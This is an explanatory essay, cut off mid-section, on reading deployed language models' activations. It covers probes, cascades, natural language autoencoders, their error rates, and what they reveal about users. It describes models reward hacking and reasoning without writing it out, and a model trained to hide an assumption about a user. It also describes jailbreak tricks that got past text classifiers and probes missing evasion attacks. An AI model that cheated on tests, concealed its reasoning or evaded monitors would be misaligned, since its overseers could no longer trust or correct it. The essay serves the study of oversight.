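# Ethical norms for reading the internal states of deployed AI models

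## What is an internal diagnostic, and where is one run on live traffic?

An internal diagnostic is a tool that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it works, to infer what it is processing or about to do. For years, researchers used these tools in laboratory experiments to find out how models work. AI companies now run some of them on live traffic, meaning the conversations and tasks that people bring to a model. Google and Anthropic use them to look for requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, OpenAI uses them to look for misbehaviour by its own models, and Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses them to find names and phone numbers in messages.

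Three parties have a stake in such a tool. The developer is the company that trains the model. An operator is a business that builds a product on the model or serves it to others, such as a shop with an AI assistant on its website. The user is the person who talks to the model or gives it a task. One company can fill two of these roles, as Google does when it offers its Gemini model in its own app.

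### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands long. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it using the tokens that came before. Each layer produces one list per token, so a prompt of 500 tokens produces 500 lists at every layer. These lists are called activations. The model uses them to compute the next token, and the software ordinarily discards them afterwards.

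A person looking at such a list would learn nothing from it, but a simple calculation can extract a good deal. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, cites studies in which small classifiers recovered from activations whether a model treated a statement as true, and whether a model with a hidden, trained-in bad behaviour was about to show it. Classifiers of this kind are probes. The plainest is the linear probe, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat as the baseline for monitoring activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the recipe that they used at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It goes like this:

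1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful (1) or harmless (0). Google's harmless examples included real user traffic with personal details removed.
2. Run every prompt through the model and record the activations at one fixed layer. Google took a layer from the middle.
3. Give the probe a list of weights, w, as long as one activation list, and a single extra number, b. For each token, multiply every number in its activation list x by the matching weight and add up the products. The result is written w·x.
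4. Average these results over all the tokens, add b, and apply the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust w and b until the harmful prompts score close to 1 and the harmless ones close to 0. The Google team made 1,000 passes over its training set.
6. Choose a threshold. From then on, a prompt that scores above it raises a flag.

Only the probe learns anything in this process. The language model stays exactly as it was.

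As a toy example, suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and training had produced the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A user's prompt has three tokens, with activations (0.2, 0.4, 0), (1.5, 0, 1) and (1, 0.5, 2). The first token gives 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0, the second gives 3.5 and the third gives 2.5. The average is 2. Adding b gives 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73. The prompt is flagged if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.9.

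Someone has to choose the threshold, because the mathematics does not determine it. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted mix of the two kinds of error, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary, non-cyber text. Setting these weights is an engineering step that also involves a judgement about whom to inconvenience.

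The average in step 4 can miss suspicious words in a long prompt. If the same three tokens start a twelve-token prompt whose other nine tokens each give 0, the average falls from 2 to 0.5 and the final score to about 0.38, which is below both thresholds. Long prompts were the main practical difficulty at Google, where probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. One of the designs the team settled on slides a ten-token window along the text, takes a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest. In the toy case, a plain average over a three-token window would bring the score back to 0.73.

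*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that produces a new score at each token of the model's reply, as the model writes it. The Anthropic researchers worried that a single odd token could cause a whole conversation to be flagged. They therefore average the results over a run of neighbouring tokens during training, so that a high score requires several suspicious tokens in a row.

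Probes appeal to companies because they are cheap to run. The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds only its own small calculation. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of serving it, and they put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model classifier's. A developer therefore has no financial reason to probe only suspicious accounts, and most of the deployments described below probe everyone's requests.

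### Cascades and timing

A probe takes little compute but makes mistakes, so it works best in a cascade, where it screens every prompt and passes the doubtful cases to a slower check that takes more compute. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, a prompt that scores at or below a lower threshold goes through, and one that scores at or above an upper threshold is flagged. A language model reads the text of anything in between and classifies it. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.95, for example, the toy prompt at 0.73 and its longer version at 0.38 would both go to the language model. The Google team found that a cascade that sent about 8% of cases to the language model made fewer errors, on their weighted measure, than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

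In this design, the probe's score alone determines what happens to a prompt above the upper threshold, and nothing reads the prompt's words. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, a high first score can only send a conversation on for a second check. Whether a probe's score is enough to determine the outcome is one of the more consequential design choices for the user.

Another choice is whether the reply waits for the probe. Khatri's Undercurrent, an open-source library for running probes on live models, supports both options. An inline probe runs while the model is producing its reply. The software waits for the probe's result before continuing, and the probe can stop the reply. An asynchronous probe reads copies of the activations from a queue while the reply goes out without waiting. It can record a score or raise a flag, but it cannot stop the reply.

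Inline probes add delay, which grows with the number of tokens and layers they read. Khatri expects at least one more token to appear after an inline probe triggers a stop on vLLM, a common program for serving many requests at once. Asynchronous probes add no delay, but when one falls behind, the library by default discards the oldest entries in its queue, so the record may have gaps. What happens when an inline probe fails is also a setting that someone has to choose. Users see the effect of an inline probe when a reply stops or never starts, but they see no sign of an asynchronous one, even though someone may act on its record a week later.

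### Natural language autoencoders

A probe measures one thing that its builders chose in advance and outputs a number. A natural language autoencoder takes an activation and outputs a description of it in ordinary words, without anyone choosing beforehand what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

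It consists of two models, each of which begins as a copy of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes in a single activation (a list of numbers) where a word of its prompt would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training compares the reconstruction with the original and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close. The rationale is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it.

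The team scores its autoencoders by the share of the variation between activations that the rebuilt versions capture. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is a perfect copy. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This method needs no labelled examples, so unlike a probe, it can find things that no one thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly included the idea that the user's real first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. But without labels, nothing in the training goal requires a description to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep the text readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries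 and then penalising drift, but the descriptions still sometimes contain invented details.

They also take a lot of computation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool generates hundreds of tokens of description for each activation, so reading every token of a long conversation would mean generating text hundreds of times its length. In May 2026 the company considered that impractical, and ruled out large-scale monitoring during training for the same reason. It had, however, used the tool in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release.

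Those audits mostly used staged scenarios, but the research also used real conversations. To find out how often Claude suspects that it is being tested, Anthropic compared test transcripts with conversations from claude.ai users who had agreed to let the company train on their data. This comparison was not live monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that it had become more urgent for Anthropic to deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

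### How text monitors differ

A text monitor, the older and more familiar way to watch a model, checks only text that a person could read, which may be the user's input, the model's output, or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before or between its answers). Llama Guard, a language model trained to sort prompts and replies into hazard categories, is a typical example. Because a text monitor needs only text, it works with any model, including one that a business can reach only through the developer's online interface. An internal diagnostic needs access to the software that runs the model, so an operator who rents a model through such an interface usually cannot attach a probe to it and depends on whatever the developer has installed.

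Khatri sees speed as a second advantage of probes, because they can raise a flag while the model is still processing the prompt, before it has written any harmful text. This slightly overstates the difference, since a text monitor that reads prompts can also step in before the reply begins, as Anthropic's first-generation safeguards did. A firmer difference is that a model can process something without writing it down, and a text monitor has no access to that.

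*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the software adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a human should look, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. Like a probe, the system needs little extra compute, largely because it reuses computations the model has stored from the conversation. This makes it similar to an internal diagnostic, but it belongs with the text monitors because Claude writes the assessment and no separate instrument reads the activations. It also gives reviewers a sentence they can check, whereas a probe gives them a number.

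### Who runs what

Google has made the plainest public statement about using probes on customers. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the "successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini". Their main experiments concern cyberattacks, and the probes read the user's prompt but not the model's reply. An appendix covers other subjects and models. Cyberattacks are a hard subject because a request to break into a system looks very much like a request from someone paid to defend it, and somewhat like everyday programming. The paper compares many designs, and we can't tell from the word "informed" which of them Gemini runs or at what threshold.

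Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers++, grew out of a defence that monitored only text. One classifier read the prompts, another read the replies, and both learned from examples generated from a written set of rules about what is allowed, which the company calls a constitution. The defence was meant to stop jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some attackers got past it by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asking the model to assemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the prompt.

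Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system in stages. They first replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the reply together with the prompt. This was harder to fool but took about 50% more computing to run. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which screened everything and sent on about a tenth of the traffic. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe on Claude's own activations. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads the text, because each caught attacks that the other missed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0's traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

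It is unclear how far this was a deployment. Anthropic describes "one month of deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic" and gives a refusal rate, as does the research paper's abstract. But the paper's introduction calls the exercise a "shadow deployment" and gives the same figure, 0.05%, as a rate of flags. Engineers normally use "shadow deployment" for a system that scores real traffic without affecting anyone. In either case, probes read the activations from real customers' conversations, but it is uncertain whether they caused any customer to be refused during the trial.

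According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, Anthropic's system reads activations from all the model's layers and covers whole exchanges, while Google's reads one middle layer and covers only the input. Both are used to detect misuse by people, and neither is designed to catch a model that misbehaves on its own.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a layered internal monitoring system built for that second purpose. Activation probes are the bottom layer, "Layer 0". The layers above are, in order, a reviewing model, an investigating AI agent, a further stage of automated investigation, and human staff. The stated aim is to detect misalignment and unauthorised actions by AI agents early enough for someone to intervene. The system is in production use in the sense that it monitors real work as it happens, but that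 work is OpenAI's own. The company treats outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model under a separate heading, and the internal system is not evidence that OpenAI runs probes on ChatGPT customers' conversations.

Rakuten is the known case of a business other than a leading AI developer running an internal diagnostic in production. It worked with Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting models, to strip personal details from messages to its AI agents before any further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* explains that the probes read the activations of a smaller "sidecar" model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, rather than those of the model that answers the customer. The sidecar runs alongside the main model and processes the same message. A sparse autoencoder first converts each of the sidecar's activations into a much longer list in which only a few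 entries are active, each ideally tied to one recognisable concept. A classifier then marks every token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

Because of the sidecar arrangement, Rakuten's diagnostic reads the customer's message through a second model's internals and does not show what the answering model is about to do. The case also gives some idea of when internal access is worth having. The probe was far better at finding personal details than the same small model was when prompted to find them. But an even smaller text classifier, trained for the task, matched the probe on one measure and beat it on another. Goodfire concedes that the text classifier is the better choice in some settings, but argues for probes because adding another one costs almost nothing once the sidecar is running. That low cost also makes it easy to extend a tool installed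 to find phone numbers so that it detects other things.

Other work mentioned alongside these deployments is still research. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes for reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task through a shortcut its designers did not intend, such as copying the answer key. The team found the signal by comparing average activations on simple examples with and without cheating, then tested the probes on three openly available models working through standard benchmarks. Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause training runs, so they would run during development and not on customer traffic.

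Tatsat and Shater of Barclays argued in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) that banks could use interpretability tools for tasks such as detecting fraud and checking compliance, and acknowledged that few banks had yet adopted them. In October 2026 they discussed their method for monitoring AI on a podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026). Neither the paper nor the podcast is evidence that Barclays uses the method in its live systems.

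Undercurrent comes without trained probes, but it handles the hard part of running them on live traffic, which is matching each activation to the right person's request when a server processes many at once. Any operator who runs an open model on its own machines can now add a probe, and would not have to announce it.

### One request, three parties

Suppose a network administrator at a hospital uses a programming assistant that a small software firm has built on a large developer's model. The administrator asks for a script that finds every machine on the network with a certain security flaw and confirms the flaw by triggering it. The purpose is defensive, but an attacker could send the same request.

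The firm's product passes the request to the developer, whose model begins to process it. An inline probe scores the activations at 0.73, between the two thresholds, and a second classifier reads the text. If the classifier clears the request, the administrator gets the script with no noticeable delay or other sign of the check. Otherwise, the administrator sees a refusal and cannot tell whether it came from the model's own training, a text monitor or a probe.

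The firm, as operator, sent text and received either text or a refusal. It did not choose the threshold and may never learn the score, but the hospital will complain to the firm. The developer chose the probe's training examples, set both thresholds, and holds any record that remains.

If the firm runs an open model on its own servers with a library such as Undercurrent, the firm sets the threshold and keeps the scores, and the company that trained the model is not involved. If the probe is asynchronous rather than inline, the administrator gets the script in either case, and any flag stays unread in a log under the hospital's account until somebody opens it.

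## What does an internal reading establish, and how often is it wrong?

A developer can monitor its model by reading the model's replies and chain of thought. The main reason to read activations as well is that there are signs this written record is becoming less complete. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

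Training choices could shrink the record further. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from a safety body that leading AI companies set up, warns that written reasoning offers a fragile view into models that technical and commercial pressures could eliminate. Its example is process supervision, which can involve training a model on its reasoning steps as well as the result. That might make the model safer but its reasoning less informative to a monitor.

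Text monitoring can still be improved. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that a weak monitor oversees a strong agent better, and benefits more from extra computing time, when it can read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the answers also helped. A developer can also replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which is similarly capable and easier to monitor but costs more to run. The choice between probes and text monitoring is therefore partly about money, since a probe costs almost nothing to run and most of these improvements need extra computing.

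### Do activations add anything to the text?

In Goodfire's study of reward hacking, the three open models tested, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, cheated in 50% to 96% of their runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Cheating here meant that a model recognised it was in a test, reasoned about hidden checks, or copied a solution from memory when instructed to work one out.

The signal is a direction, d, which is a list of numbers. The team computed it by subtracting the average activation on its honest coding examples from the average on its cheating ones. The larger the product d·x for a new activation x, the more that activation resembles the cheating examples. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the passages of internet text that scored highest on it. One was about computer makers that tune their machines to do well in speed tests, and another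 was about an image-processing system that used an almost invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that language models reading the chain of thought missed, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data.

This is good evidence that activations carry a usable signal, but weaker evidence about how such a probe would perform on live traffic. Cheating was at least as common as honest work in these tests, so almost any flag had a good chance of being right. When a probe flags a run that a text monitor passed, someone has to check what the agent did to tell hidden cheating from a false positive.

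Goodfire, which sells tools of this kind, also argues that having a second language model judge every output is too slow and expensive. It cites Anthropic's investigation of recent cybersecurity incidents, which involved 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's self-assessment system judges text at little extra cost, which weakens that argument.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, October 2026) reported a more sceptical result. The researchers gave four open models anecdotes from online forums whose posters asked whether they had behaved badly. The prompt also hinted at which answer the user wanted, and a monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers switched off written reasoning, so the monitor had none to read.

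One monitor used the model's activations from the original exchange. Others used activations the same model produced when it processed an altered copy. One copy was paraphrased, another put the whole exchange inside a single message, and a third began with an instruction explaining that the conversation was a replay. The team scored each monitor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

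The monitors scored between 0.96 and 0.98 with the original activations, depending on the model, and between 0.95 and 0.97 with the single-message copies. Across this task and a second one, in which an agent reviewed computer code, the original activations never beat the best of the copies by more than 0.014. The original activations helped more on exchanges where slightly rewording the question changed whether the hint made a difference.

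The result suggests that most of the signal comes from what is in the transcript and can be found outside the original computation. It does not prove that text alone is enough, because every monitor in this comparison read activations of some kind. A developer that has kept a transcript and the version of the model that produced it can rerun a disputed case, even if it threw the activations away. Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt their "original" activations by replaying the exact text, and got nearly the same performance as with the live ones.

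The test was also narrow, with two possible answers to each question and no long tasks. An agent that works for hours may leave traces in its activations that a replay with slightly different wording would not reproduce.

### What the error tests found

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. In Google's tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.58% of short attack prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read the text of the same prompts, flagged 0.3% and also missed 8.58%.

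The team measured the 0.7% figure only on coding prompts, having used other kinds of ordinary prompts to choose the threshold. It is therefore not an estimate for everything people ask Gemini.

The researchers chose that split to test how well probes work under distribution shift, a difference between the data a diagnostic was trained on and the data it is used on. The most severe shift was in length. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden inside prompts that were mostly computer code and nearly as long as Gemini could accept.

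| Monitor | False flags, ordinary short prompts | False flags, ordinary long prompts | Misses, short attacks | Misses, attacks in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

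The plain linear probe looked mediocre but usable on short prompts and was close to useless on long ones, where averaging dilutes the signal. A company that had tested it only on short prompts would have had no warning of this. Scoring the same kind of probe by its highest running average fixed the misses, but raised the rate of false flags on ordinary long prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%. The selected design missed less than the plain probe and raised fewer false flags than the running-average version. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

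The selected probe still missed 26.25% of attacks in which the harmful purpose emerged over several turns, compared with 13.51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users, and perhaps models too, may also find ways to evade a monitor. The probe missed 42.46% of the attacks in a set that the team built to test for evasion.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for a broader category: conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on artificial examples and tested them on six outside collections of prompts, where the average AUROC was above 0.91. But when they set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless cases, their best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model they tested detected 55%.

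Both figures can be true at once because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no company would tolerate on live traffic. A tool that screens millions of people should be judged by how much it catches when it flags almost nobody. McKenzie and colleagues also discarded ambiguous examples and those that their labelling model labelled with low confidence, so real conversations are probably harder to classify.

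An overall error rate can also hide differences between users. Suppose that 5% of a service's traffic is in one language, and that a probe wrongly flags 5% of that traffic and 0.47% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is still about 0.7%, but messages in that language are more than ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

The main results from Google separate prompts by length, number of turns and type of attack, which would not reveal a gap like this. McKenzie and colleagues varied the language and style of their training examples, and one of their test collections came from multilingual safety research, but their main comparisons are between datasets. Neither set of results shows how a probe performs on text written in a dialect or by people using a second language.

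### Anthropic's refusal figures

Anthropic's numbers look much better but are less comparable than they seem. Cunningham and colleagues report that Constitutional Classifiers++ refused 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which measured how much the original system raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, an increase of about 19 refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their own systems on production traffic, the version they call the last generation refused 0.073%. Two intermediate versions without a probe refused 0.038% and 0.036%, both less than the final system. The probe greatly reduced the computing required and improved resistance to attack. Hired testers found one serious weakness in roughly 1,700 hours of attempts.

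The 0.05% figure is the share of all traffic that was flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it isn't a false positive rate either. A system that flagged only real attempts to build weapons and one that flagged only chemistry students could both produce it.

In the first stage of the same trial, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic on for a second check, and the two stages together flagged 0.05%. So the full system flagged about one in every 110 exchanges that the probe sent on. Anthropic had deliberately set the first threshold low, because a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computing. But if the company had refused every request the probe flagged, it would have refused more than one in twenty.

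### When harmful requests are rare

Error rates alone do not tell us how far to trust a flag. That depends on how common the harmful cases are. If p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, 10 million exchanges include 100 harmful ones and 9,999,900 harmless ones. At the error rates of Google's selected probe on short prompts, a monitor would flag about 91 of the harmful exchanges and 0.7% of the harmless ones, or about 70,000. Only 91 of the roughly 70,091 flags, or about 0.13%, would be correct. A conversation is therefore very probably harmless if all we know about it is that the probe flagged it.

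A second check makes the flags much more reliable. Suppose that Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the text of every flagged exchange, and that its errors are independent of the probe's. It wrongly confirms 0.3% of the 70,000 false flags, which leaves 210, and correctly confirms about 84 of the 91 true ones. Now 84 of the 294 remaining flags are right, or about 28%, but seven more attacks are missed. A team could read 294 exchanges in a few days, but not 70,000.

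The table repeats the calculation for other shares of harmful traffic.

| Harmful exchanges | Flags that are right, probe alone | Flags that are right, after an independent second check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13% | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 98% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row is close to the conditions of Goodfire's experiment, where at least half the runs involved cheating. With the same error rates, 99% of a tool's flags can be correct in those conditions but only 0.13% on a public chatbot.

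Assuming that the two checks err independently overstates their combined accuracy, because both will tend to flag a harmless prompt that resembles an attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.09% of harmless questions about security. If the probe's false flags were mostly on prompts like these, the second check would also flag nearly 9,900 of them, and fewer than 1% of the flags left after both checks would be correct.

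The second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. Cunningham and colleagues had several classifiers rank the same attempted jailbreaks, and the rankings from a probe and a text classifier agreed less than those from two text classifiers. This is a reason to pair a probe with a check that uses the text itself. However, their comparison covered only attacks, and most of the problem here is in harmless traffic.

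By the same calculation, Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% would produce 5,000 flags in 10 million exchanges. If only 100 of those exchanges are harmful, at most 100 of the flags, or 2%, can be correct. The real share of exchanges that seek help with weapons may be higher than 1 in 100,000, since a determined attacker can send thousands of messages. Without an estimate of that share, we can infer little from a flag rate about how many innocent people a system refuses.

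### What a score means

A probe's score, which runs from 0 to 1, is a probability only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the cases scoring 0.8, for example, are positive. McKenzie and colleagues describe their probes' calibration as imperfect. They planned to have a second model check the cases the probe was least sure about. Scores near 0.5 would have been the natural choice, but because of the imperfect calibration they used the scores closest to the middle of the ranking.

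Even a probe that was perfectly calibrated in the laboratory would be miscalibrated on live traffic, because harmful prompts are much rarer there. The test sets used, like many others, were half positive and half negative. If a probe is perfectly calibrated on a cyberattack test set of that kind, a score of 0.73 means the odds are 2.7 to 1 that the prompt is harmful. On a service where only 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the same score means the chance is about 1 in 37,000.

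A reviewer, an operator or a court might misread the log entry "0.73, cyberattack" as a 73% likelihood of guilt. Before passing a score on to anyone, a developer should convert it to the share of flags at that score that turned out to be right.

### A concept is not an intention

Even when a probe correctly detects what the model is processing, it doesn't establish what the person wanted. If an attacker sent the hospital administrator's request word for word, after the same preceding conversation, the model would compute essentially the same activations, so no probe could tell the two people apart.

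A probe learns to reproduce someone's labels. At Google, security experts labelled many of the attacks. McKenzie and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o, and they acknowledge that their probes may have learned only GPT-4o's criteria for high-stakes text. Human annotators largely agreed with those labels, which is reassuring, but their agreement shows only that people would have sorted the text in the same way and gives no evidence about the people who wrote it.

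Probes can also be misled by the topic of a conversation, or even by a single word. In one of McKenzie's test prompts, someone asked whether it was wrong to have left by an emergency exit to collect a food delivery. The probe classed the prompt as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did, as one would expect if it responded partly to the topic.

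The same gap exists when the suspect is the model. The passages that best matched Goodfire's cheating direction described cheating by others, so a model helping a student with an essay on rigged speed tests might score highly on it without cheating. However, an investigator can usually check the record of an agent's actions to see whether it opened the answer key, while a user's intentions leave no such record. A flag about a model's conduct can therefore lead to proof more often than a flag about a person's intentions.

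A low score is also limited as evidence. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using such tools to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". A developer can collect examples of cyberattacks and measure how many a probe misses. But nobody has a large collection of real cases in which an advanced model secretly worked against its developer, so the false negative rate for such cases is largely guesswork.

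### Descriptions in words

A natural language autoencoder seems to avoid some of these problems because it produces sentences that a reviewer can read and judge. But a fluent sentence is also more persuasive than a number, even when it contains an invented detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they supported the findings in their case studies with independent methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changed too.

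The reconstruction score does not replace such checks, because a description can score well as a whole and still contain a false sentence, and the score does not show which sentence is false. Oldfield and colleagues also cite earlier work in which tools given only the text did as well as tools that put activations into words, at least on questions of factual recall. A description may therefore be a plausible guess that a reviewer could have made by reading the conversation.

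*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) proposes a method whose output is easier to check. A model receives an activation and writes a passage intended to produce a similar activation in the model under study, rather than a description of the activation. Anyone with access to the model under study can run the passage through it and measure how closely the activations match. In a test on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the method recreated unfamiliar activations better than a natural language autoencoder did. A close match establishes that the model responds similarly to the passage and the original text. A reviewer still has to work out what the two texts have in common, which may be a writing style or a topic rather than the thing under investigation.

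Anthropic's Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that methods for translating activations into text had become the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Similarly, *Loss of oversight* (May 2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls methods that examine a model's internals a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for the decline of other kinds of monitoring. It distinguishes simple probes, which companies have begun to use in production, from more advanced techniques that remain experimental. AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

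### What should a developer have to show first?

McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes caught little at a 1% false positive rate, so they conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user. They consider a higher false positive rate acceptable where a flag only leads to further analysis.

A probe's reading alone is enough to send an exchange to a second check, because a mistake wastes only a little computing. It can also be enough for a developer to pause its own training run or an internal agent, since a false alarm mostly affects the developer, which can investigate immediately. But a reading should not be the only evidence for a conclusion about a person. If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, that conclusion would be wrong more than 99% of the time at the error rates Google measured, and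 even a perfect reading would not establish the person's purpose.

Refusing a single reply falls in between. In Google's cascade, a probe's score can be enough to trigger a refusal by itself. Whether it should be depends on how often the flags above the upper threshold are right, which the overall error rates don't show. A developer could find out by having people read a random sample of those flags. Automatic refusal is reasonable if most of them are right, but if only 1 in 700 is, the threshold is in the wrong place.

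Developers should do that sampling before they let any reading affect users, using the live threshold and the service's own traffic, including long prompts, extended conversations and the languages its users write in. Reviewers also need to read some exchanges that raised no flag, or the developer will learn nothing about what the probe misses. Confirming a very low error rate requires a large sample. In the example above, the probe's false positive rate would have to fall from 0.7% to about 1 in 109,000 for half of all flags to be right. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless exchanges with no false flags.

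These results go out of date when users change what they ask or when the model changes, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model. McKenzie and colleagues found that updating a probe with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it will be used can improve it noticeably. However, the updated probe's error rates must be measured again before anyone relies on it.

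## What do a model's activations reveal about the person using it?

A language model adapts its answers to the person it seems to be talking to. It may describe a drug's side effects one way to a nurse and another way to a worried parent, even if neither has said who they are. The cues it picks up affect its activations, whether or not they show in its reply. A diagnostic that reads those activations can turn the cues into an explicit record about the user, such as "woman, probably a teacher".

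### Estimates the model never states

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a simple way to elicit a model's guesses about a user. A made-up user mentions one fact, such as regularly lifting heavy weights at the gym. The model then has to fill in the box of basic facts for a Wikipedia article about this person, including gender, country of origin, occupation and religion, none of which the user has given. The researchers used this exercise to look for the neurons behind the guesses. They note that such guesses may concern legally protected traits, and that users might want to know about the guesses or correct them.

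A model can also act on a guess about the user without stating it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to answer as if it knew the user's gender but never to reveal this, then tested whether auditors could find out which gender it had assumed. Because the researchers trained the model to do this, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary models do it.

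Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, reveal guesses like these even when no one asks for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned a user's gender or occupation when the conversation gave enough evidence to infer it. A careful reader of the conversation could often infer the same things, but a reviewer who opens the description to investigate something else will find the user's gender already stated.

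Some of these records will be wrong. Claude answered one English prompt in Russian because it had inferred, from what the researchers call spurious cues, that the user was a Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They found the same pattern in four other conversations, where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The Russian conversation also involved suicide and self-harm, so a log of the descriptions would have linked a person in distress to a nationality the model had inferred because of a fault in its training data.

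### How accurate are the guesses?

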